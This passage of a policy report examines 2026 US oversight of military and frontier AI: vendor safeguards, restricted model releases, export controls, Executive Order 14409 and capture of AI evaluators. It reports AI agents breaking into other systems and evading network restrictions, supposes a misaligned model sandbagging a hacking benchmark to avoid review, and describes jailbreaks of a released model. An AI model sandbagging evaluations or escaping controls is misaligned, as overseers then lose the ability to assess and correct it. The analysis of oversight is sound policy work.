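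The surveillance dispute, by contrast, does not depend much on reliability. If Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, a promise to obey the law may protect Americans very little. A vendor's contract can add some protection, but only until the agency switches vendors, whereas a rule from Congress would apply to any model the agency bought.

### What a vendor can see and control

Anthropic's evidence in the California case gives an unusually detailed picture of the safeguards on a military model:

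| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will do and refuse | Does the same, with changes for government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Bans a longer list of uses | Banned fewer uses, and Anthropic could not see whether users obeyed |

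The monitoring on Claude Gov could still be useful if someone at the Pentagon reads the risk scores. But Anthropic could not learn from them, compare them with what it saw among civilian customers, or notice that something had gone wrong.

Once Claude Gov runs on a classified network, training is the only Anthropic safeguard that still works without the customer's help. The D.C. Circuit treated that training as a supply chain risk. A vendor that wants to avoid the same label could weaken its model's training, but would then have to rely on the customer to notice when the model misbehaves.

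The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those from people and earlier models. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, which makes them more independent.

But testing with prompts may not be enough to find a hidden fault, as the auditing game by Marks and colleagues suggested. Michael's worry about hidden faults in future models is therefore reasonable, though he applied it to only one supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals, so a better response might be to require training records and deeper access from every vendor.

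#### How other vendors responded

At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Google and xAI also signed new Pentagon contracts during the dispute. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" in all such contracts, so these companies presumably accepted some form of that term.

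OpenAI says it kept control differently, by running its own safeguards in a cloud-only deployment. If this works as described, OpenAI can see and correct much more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and his criticism is hard to test while the system's details remain secret.

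OpenAI's approach also has the weakness that the Pentagon feared in Anthropic. A vendor that can update its safeguards during an operation can, in principle, change what the model will do partway through. Officials cited this power as a danger when they wrongly thought Anthropic had it, but they accepted a version of it from OpenAI. Perhaps they trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps the contract limits what the company may change and when.

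Some employees of the vendors that signed took Anthropic's side. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. People like these are among the few who could recognize a serious alignment problem in a military model. If they believe public criticism could lose their employer its federal business, they may keep quiet about faults in the models as well as policy.

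### One customer among many

The Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems, but it could not get exclusive use of the model or stop others from using it. The wider orders might have come closer to stopping others. Anthropic told the court that the orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

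Lin's injunction in March limited the damage, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. By the summer, the Pentagon contract was worth only a tiny share of that revenue. An AI company that depended on defence orders would have found it much harder to refuse Hegseth's terms or spend months in court.

In October, when the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, millions of civilians could still use it. This was the opposite of the claimed scenario in which defence agencies become the only holders of frontier models. But Hegseth's order showed that a government can threaten a developer's civilian business without a safety law, and in June the government had used export powers to restrict another Anthropic model directly.

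## Frontier models restricted to selected users in 2026

For much of 2026, only selected organizations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI at full strength. These are the closest cases so far to frontier AI being held by a few, though the armed forces were never the only users.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Staged releases date back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps to give people time to study the risks, according to RUSI. Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It kept the model from the public and offered it to 40 to 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. By June, about 200 organizations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos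 still have access after US order*.

Only some US government agencies were among these users. The NSA, an intelligence agency, had the model by April 19, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have it. Dozens of private companies also got the model before CISA did. It is not publicly known whether any combat units used it.

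Anthropic said at first that no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release. RUSI notes that some observers suspected a publicity stunt. Less than three months later, on June 9, the company launched a public version, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that block requests related to hacking.

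Anthropic followed the same pattern on September 1. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same month, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It released a version of Astra to the public that refuses advanced hacking requests and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It is unclear who these testers were or whether any worked for the military.

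### The June export directive

On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reported that the company now needed a licence to provide any Mythos or Fable model to a "foreign person" anywhere. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

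Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, including major companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI said it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request rather than under an export order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

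Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Mythos 5 at first returned only to the approved US organizations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for its other partners.

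#### The reasons for the order

Lutnick's letter cited the law but did not explain the danger. The dispute turned out to be mainly about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It then gave the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose, but outsiders with access to the other models could repeat them.

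The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was never on general sale. The order may have covered it because, according to Semafor, US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He suggested that the evaluation was CAISI's work, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress had asked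 for the technical evaluations behind the order, but none is known to be public.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. A letter of this kind takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Kessler said it also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

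The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads controlled technical plans, the law treats the plans as exported to Canada. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

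To apply these laws to ordinary users of Fable 5, Commerce had to make three claims, and all of them are open to challenge:

1. **An AI model is controlled technology.** The weights fit this description best, Rozenshtein argues, but Anthropic keeps them on its servers. A control on the weights alone would affect the company's foreign staff and not its customers.
2. **Answering a prompt releases that technology.** Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.
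3. **A risk from a few countries justifies a ban on all foreigners.** Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this basis.

The government's best answer to the second objection is that a rival could copy some of Fable's abilities without ever seeing its weights, by distillation, which means asking Fable a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But existing software rules weigh against this argument, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

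Rozenshtein mentions a narrower theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. That could justify blocking certain answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking all foreigners from using the model, even for unrelated tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

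Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not separate them from other users, although the order did not bar Americans. A developer that verified its users' nationality could obey a similar order and keep its American customers, which would produce a national monopoly on the model rather than a military one.

### What the directive did to safety work

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the models that the government wanted the company to fix. Rozenshtein warned that the order might shut out some of the researchers best able to fix them. The second letter let the foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic has not said how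 many of its researchers lost access or whether the work would have gone faster with them.

The UK AI Security Institute was also helping test Fable 5. It had worked on the safeguards before the launch, along with the US government and private testers. A few days before the order, the head of its red team said it had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak would unblock a wide range of dangerous tasks, so it would be much more serious than what Amazon had found. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had yet completed one.

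TechSpot reported that the order locked the institute out of systems it was evaluating. This is plausible, because the institute is foreign and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, but the institute does not seem to have confirmed it. If the report is right, an order about weak safeguards interrupted one of the teams closest to finding a serious weakness. These teams were testing mainly for misuse rather than for hidden aims in the model, but testing for either requires access to the model.

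Outlook Business reports that Cisco and the cybersecurity company Dragos confirmed they still had the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access despite an earlier invitation. The NSA may well have kept access too, since the order restricted only foreigners, but no public source confirms this or rules it out. We also don't know whether any agency had its own copy of Mythos 5 that kept running while Anthropic's customers were cut off.

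Foreign testers have not regained all their access since then. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar US organizations received it (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). No known government order required this. One refusal is weak evidence of a lasting change, but such a change would be worrying because foreign evaluators have less reason than a US agency to protect a model that the US government depends on.

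### How these cases compare with the claim about safety rules

| Restriction in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | 40 to 50 organizations, later about 200 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | No customers | Commerce barred foreigners, and Anthropic switched the models off |
| Mythos 5, from June 26 | More than 100 US institutions | Commerce |
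| GPT-5.6, from June 26 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Mythos 5.1, from September 1 | Vetted partners | Anthropic |
| Astra's full cyber capabilities, from September | A small group of testers | OpenAI |

No civilian safety law caused any of these restrictions. The developers acted on their own judgement or at the government's request, and the Commerce Department used a power meant for foreign threats. The stated worries concerned safety, so a licensing law might have held back the same models. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a law letting the government block dangerous releases a few days before Lutnick's letter arrived. But no case in 2026 fits the original claim that safety legislation would leave defence agencies as the only holders of frontier models.

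Most of the selected users also did not fit that claim. Anthropic and Commerce favoured organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, such as software companies. Government agencies were on the list but had no exclusive rights, and no developer had to replace its civilian income with defence contracts.

Officials gained more influence over who was selected. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, but Lutnick's letter of June 26 had a list attached. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating which organizations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to a copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That month, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools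 at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme.

A government that can choose who uses a model could restrict it to its own agencies. The developer would have to agree, or a court would have to accept a much broader reading of export law, which does not ordinarily stop one American from selling to another. Still, this seems a more direct way for the government to gain sole possession of a model than a safety law with a military exemption, because Congress would not have to act.

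### How long a restricted lead lasts

The restrictions on public versions were brief. Fable 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview, and the export controls lasted 18 days. But Fable 5 was a filtered version, and full access to a Mythos model was still restricted in September, five months after the first release.

Open-weight models limit this advantage. A September report from Mozilla estimated that they were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026). Many of them come from China, so neither a US developer nor the Commerce Department can withdraw them. If the estimate held for hacking, anyone with enough hardware could have had a model as good at it as Mythos Preview by about mid-August.

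That may be too optimistic. RUSI says the evidence for a lag of a few months is disputed, and that closed models are still better at the hardest part of hacking, which is working out how to exploit a weakness. Even a lag that short could matter a great deal to an army at war.

Even if open-weight models caught up with each version after four months, Anthropic's small group of partners could still always have the best model, because they would already have the next version. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after nine weeks, and Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after another twelve.

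Because of this lag, alignment researchers would have to wait a few months to study an open-weight model of similar ability, but they would then have its weights, which Anthropic's ordinary customers never get. Like civilian use of related models, such research could reveal faults shared with the restricted model but not faults caused by secret training. It would work only as long as the companies behind open-weight models, many of them Chinese, kept publishing their best ones.

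## Security agencies as evaluators of AI safety

In June 2026, President Trump assigned the National Security Agency to decide which AI models are powerful enough for early government review. In October, he put the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, in charge of a task force on AI policy. Security officials now help judge models that security agencies want to use. This creates a risk of capture, in which an overseer serves the body it oversees, or a single mission, instead of the public.

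### How an overseer is captured

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can gain a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses only a little, so the industry organizes and lobbies, and most of the public never notices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which protected railways from competition. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to have looser limits.

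Almost every rule helps somebody, so this theory makes capture easy to allege. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards a special interest.
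3. That the special interest wanted this change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains something from the regulator, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulator or a completely new one. In the same book, James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials adopt the outlook of people they admire or meet every day, without any bribe or job offer.

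Capture theory fits security agencies awkwardly, because an agency such as the NSA serves its purpose when it puts security first. A president who openly assigns a safety review to an intelligence agency may have different priorities from his critics. By the strict standard, that decision is capture only if the agency or its contractors worked to bring it about.

One well-documented case that comes close to meeting the standard involves the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that now houses the main American centre for testing AI. In 2006, NIST approved several methods of generating random numbers for encryption, including one the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever designed this method could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013,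 after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. An advisory committee then told NIST to build up its own expertise so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

NIST was a civilian body and published its standards, so neither of those features was enough to protect it. Five signs can help show whether an AI overseer is in a similar position:

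- **Mandate:** Its official duties leave out alignment or put the security mission first.
- **Staff:** Its leaders come from the bodies it should check, or those bodies control its budget and posts.
- **Access to information:** It sees only what the overseen body chooses to provide.
- **Publication:** It keeps its methods and results secret, or publishes only findings that suit its government.
- **Power to act:** It cannot delay or stop a model that a security agency wants to use.

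A body can show some of these signs because it is new or underfunded, so they are reasons to investigate further but do not prove capture.

### The British institute after its change of name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry.

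The institute remained part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry that also promotes the AI industry. The ministry's announcement of the institute's new name included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Capture by companies, the kind Stigler described, is therefore at least as plausible here as capture by the security services. The institute has also recruited from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, who has led its research, came from Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before that. Recruits like him bring knowledge that the institute could hardly find elsewhere, but they may also share the companies' assumptions.

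Alignment work continued under the new name. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research, with Anthropic among its backers. In December, it reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. It also published the auditing game on sandbagging, in which its blue team did worse than chance. These findings were unwelcome to the companies and to a ministry that wants people to adopt AI, and the sandbagging result was also unwelcome to the institute itself.

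Its main weakness is that it depends on developers for access. It cannot demand a model or stop a release, and Anthropic reportedly did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before launch. Outsiders also cannot tell which findings it has held back at the request of a company or a security agency.

### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute began work at NIST in early 2024. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that national security had served as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

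CAISI's new duties were to run voluntary, unclassified tests for "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, to compare American AI with foreign AI, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. The announcement mentioned covert malicious behaviour as something to look for in adversaries' AI systems. Hidden aims could just as easily arise in an American model, and American agencies mostly use American models.

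In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding is useful, but publishing a Chinese competitor's faults is an easy test of CAISI's independence compared with publishing a serious alignment fault in a model that the Pentagon was using.

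### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed forces to test their own weapons strictly enough. The director has a legal right to the Pentagon's test records and sends an annual report to Congress. A major weapon cannot normally enter full production until the director has reported on whether it works. The Pentagon therefore has to face any bad results before it spends most of the money, though the director cannot veto production.

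In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the cuts followed concern inside the Pentagon about the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. If that concern led to the cuts, this case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's third condition, because the people facing scrutiny would have acted to weaken it.

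The effect on frontier models is harder to judge. The office mainly examines large weapons programmes, so it may never examine a chatbot that the Pentagon buys as a prototype. But it could examine a targeting system that runs on a frontier model, and it would then have half as many people to find out whether the model behaves differently in combat conditions.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up early government review of AI models in five steps:

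1. Officials from the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking skills and a threshold score.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials on cybersecurity and science. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
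4. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI. The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when trusted partners receive the release, so the public may have to wait longer.

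Officials may not use this part of the order to require a licence or permit, but the order leaves their other legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to demand a licence for two of Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the order as a shift towards federal oversight, and it is more oversight than the administration had wanted a year earlier.

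#### What the benchmark leaves out

The order does not contain the words "alignment" or "safety", and its threshold depends only on how well a model can hack. It would cover a model that is excellent at hacking and does exactly what its users ask, but not one that is mediocre at hacking and lies to its users about its work or could help someone build a biological weapon.

Hacking skill matters to alignment because a misaligned model can do more harm if it can break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. NSA staff could also use their 30 days to look for hidden aims, but the order contains no instruction to do so and no provision for a delay if the result is bad.

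A misaligned model could deliberately underperform on the cyber benchmark, fall below the threshold and avoid review. The order provides for confidentiality and protection of developers' intellectual property, but it does not specify whether the government's access includes retraining, the most useful method in the British auditing game.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could otherwise train models to score just below the threshold, and the tasks might reveal how the NSA attacks foreign networks. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some alignment researchers might see them. The NSA would have a lot of influence over which researchers saw them.

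#### How the government has carried it out

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the resulting rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A small company that has not seen the rules will find it harder to prepare for a review than a competitor that attended the meeting. A closed process therefore risks favouring the large companies, a risk Stigler would have recognized.

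On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized two parts of the process. First, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role. Second, the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so companies cannot tell whether they qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose fairly.

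The article proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. These private non-profits work mainly for government agencies, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Cleared agencies would still make the final decisions.

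This would reduce the influence of AI companies on the assessment. It would do less to reduce the influence of the security mission, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The article counts the assessors' close relations with the agencies as an advantage. Those relations would speed up the work, but an assessor that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract may hesitate to fault a model that the Pentagon wants. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre of this type for the Commerce Department. Its assessors would have a civilian sponsor, though they would need clearances to examine classified versions of models.

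### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed an order that adopted the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord that accompanied the order as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board supervision. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, which is close to a definition of alignment. They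 also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking in unintended ways.

#### Who runs the task force

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy on AI and put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

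- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

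The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, its report is due around February 12, 2027. The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will go to Trump and his chief of staff, and no published rule requires them to release it.

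At the meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats, and "model control and accountability". The first two are familiar security subjects, and the third could include alignment. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

#### Reporting incidents

Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

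In their first case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent this from happening again. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he cited the incident as a reason to consider making reporting mandatory. The charter also raises that possibility.

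A compulsory system would give officials evidence of misalignment that companies might prefer not to disclose. But the person building it also wrote the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic, and a federal judge found that the blacklisting was largely a response to public criticism. A company that expected similar treatment might report as little as the rules allowed.

Anthropic could not see what Claude Gov did on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it could not have reported an incident there. MeriTalk describes a process in which federal agencies would also help identify harms, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to report failures of its own systems, or to whom.

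#### Events since October

On October 20, the NSA, CISA and NIST's testing centre (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) published guidance on "SI control incidents". The NSA (2026) defines these as cases in which AI agents take significant real-world actions the user did not intend. Its examples include agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. The guidance lists ten practices for preparing for and responding to such incidents, especially during testing, and the agencies urge its use on military networks and by defence contractors.

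Security agencies can therefore work on a problem close to alignment and publish advice about it. But the advice is about incidents that somebody notices, so it helps organizations deal with an agent that has broken out of a test more than with a model that behaves well until the test is over.

On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force aims to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders also wants to strengthen routine risk reporting and press companies to keep internal safeguards on how their systems behave.

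On December 3, members of the Super Intelligence Force met SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment "around critical areas" |
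| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

This goes further on alignment than Executive Order 14409, but each company will hire its own auditor, which could create the kind of dependence Stigler warned about. The announced dates also leave open what training records the auditors will see and whether they will examine versions built for classified networks.

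*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write and enforce its own standards. He has pointed to risk management in finance as a model. Democrats in Congress object that the task force has no legislation behind it and cannot replace enforceable safeguards. The task force's power depends heavily on Trump, who has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

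### The case for security agencies

Someone has to examine the models that agencies use in secret, and a civilian body without clearances cannot do it. In its proposal for a federal law, OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no private company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Testers need that knowledge to tell whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, and most civilian bodies could not acquire it on their own.

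The NSA's technical record also counts in its favour. Its secret evaluation of the Skipjack cipher has held up. Its staff understand how skilled attackers hide inside a network, and intelligence agencies have long had to find insiders who pass every security check and then betray them. This experience could help the NSA look for a model that is hiding something.

Security agencies also have more authority over AI companies than research institutes do. When Clayton told Anthropic to help repair the damage from its visa applications, the company had strong reasons to listen, whereas a research institute could only have asked. Agencies that rely on a model also suffer if it fails, so they have a reason to find its faults early, as the US Navy had with its reactors.

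This incentive works best when failures are obvious. An intelligence model that slightly distorts its reports might look like a success for years. The NSA could also gain from a model that is good at hacking. If the model finds a software flaw, the agency may have to choose between having the flaw fixed and keeping it secret to spy on foreign networks. Fixing it would usually be better for public safety.

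The British institute's example suggests that a body can test for security threats and still publish bad news. Because the institute belongs to a civilian ministry, its example is a better argument for giving civilian evaluators clearances and security expertise than for having an intelligence agency do the evaluation.

### Which signs of capture are present

In the table, "present" means that the warning sign is there.

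| Body | Mandate | Staff | Access to information | Publication | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Partly: security focus, but alignment work continues | Partly: civilian ministry, but many ties to companies | Present: developers decide | Absent | Present: it cannot stop a model |
| NIST's testing centre | Present: security risks and American competitiveness | Unknown | Present: testing is voluntary | Unknown: the clearest case concerns Chinese models | Present: it cannot stop a model |
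| Pentagon's testing office | Absent: independent testing is its legal duty | Present: Hegseth halved it | Absent: it has a legal right to records | Partly: it reports to Congress, but some results are secret | Partly: it can expose faults but has no veto |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Present: hacking skills only | Present: it is part of the Pentagon | Partly: voluntary access for up to 30 days | Present: secret benchmark | Present: it would have to act against its own mission |
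| Super Intelligence Force | Partly: model control, but also American leadership | Partly: intelligence chair, with civilian vice chairs | Unknown: reporting system unfinished | Unknown: report not yet due | Unknown: it depends on the president |

The NSA's role shows the most signs of capture, but the strict standard is harder to meet. There is little public evidence that the agency sought control of AI testing to weaken it, and before June 2026 the United States had no stronger federal review to displace. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the arrangement is at worst weak capture, since some review of dangerous hacking skills is probably better than none. It would become more harmful if officials treated a model that passed the NSA's review as safe in general, because the review was not designed to test whether the model was aligned.

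## Overseeing secret programmes: existing bodies and proposals for AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes AI in military and intelligence work as a "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, because even its users may not know how it reaches its answers, and the outer box is the official secrecy around it. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss the idea in the podcast episode *The Double Black Box*.

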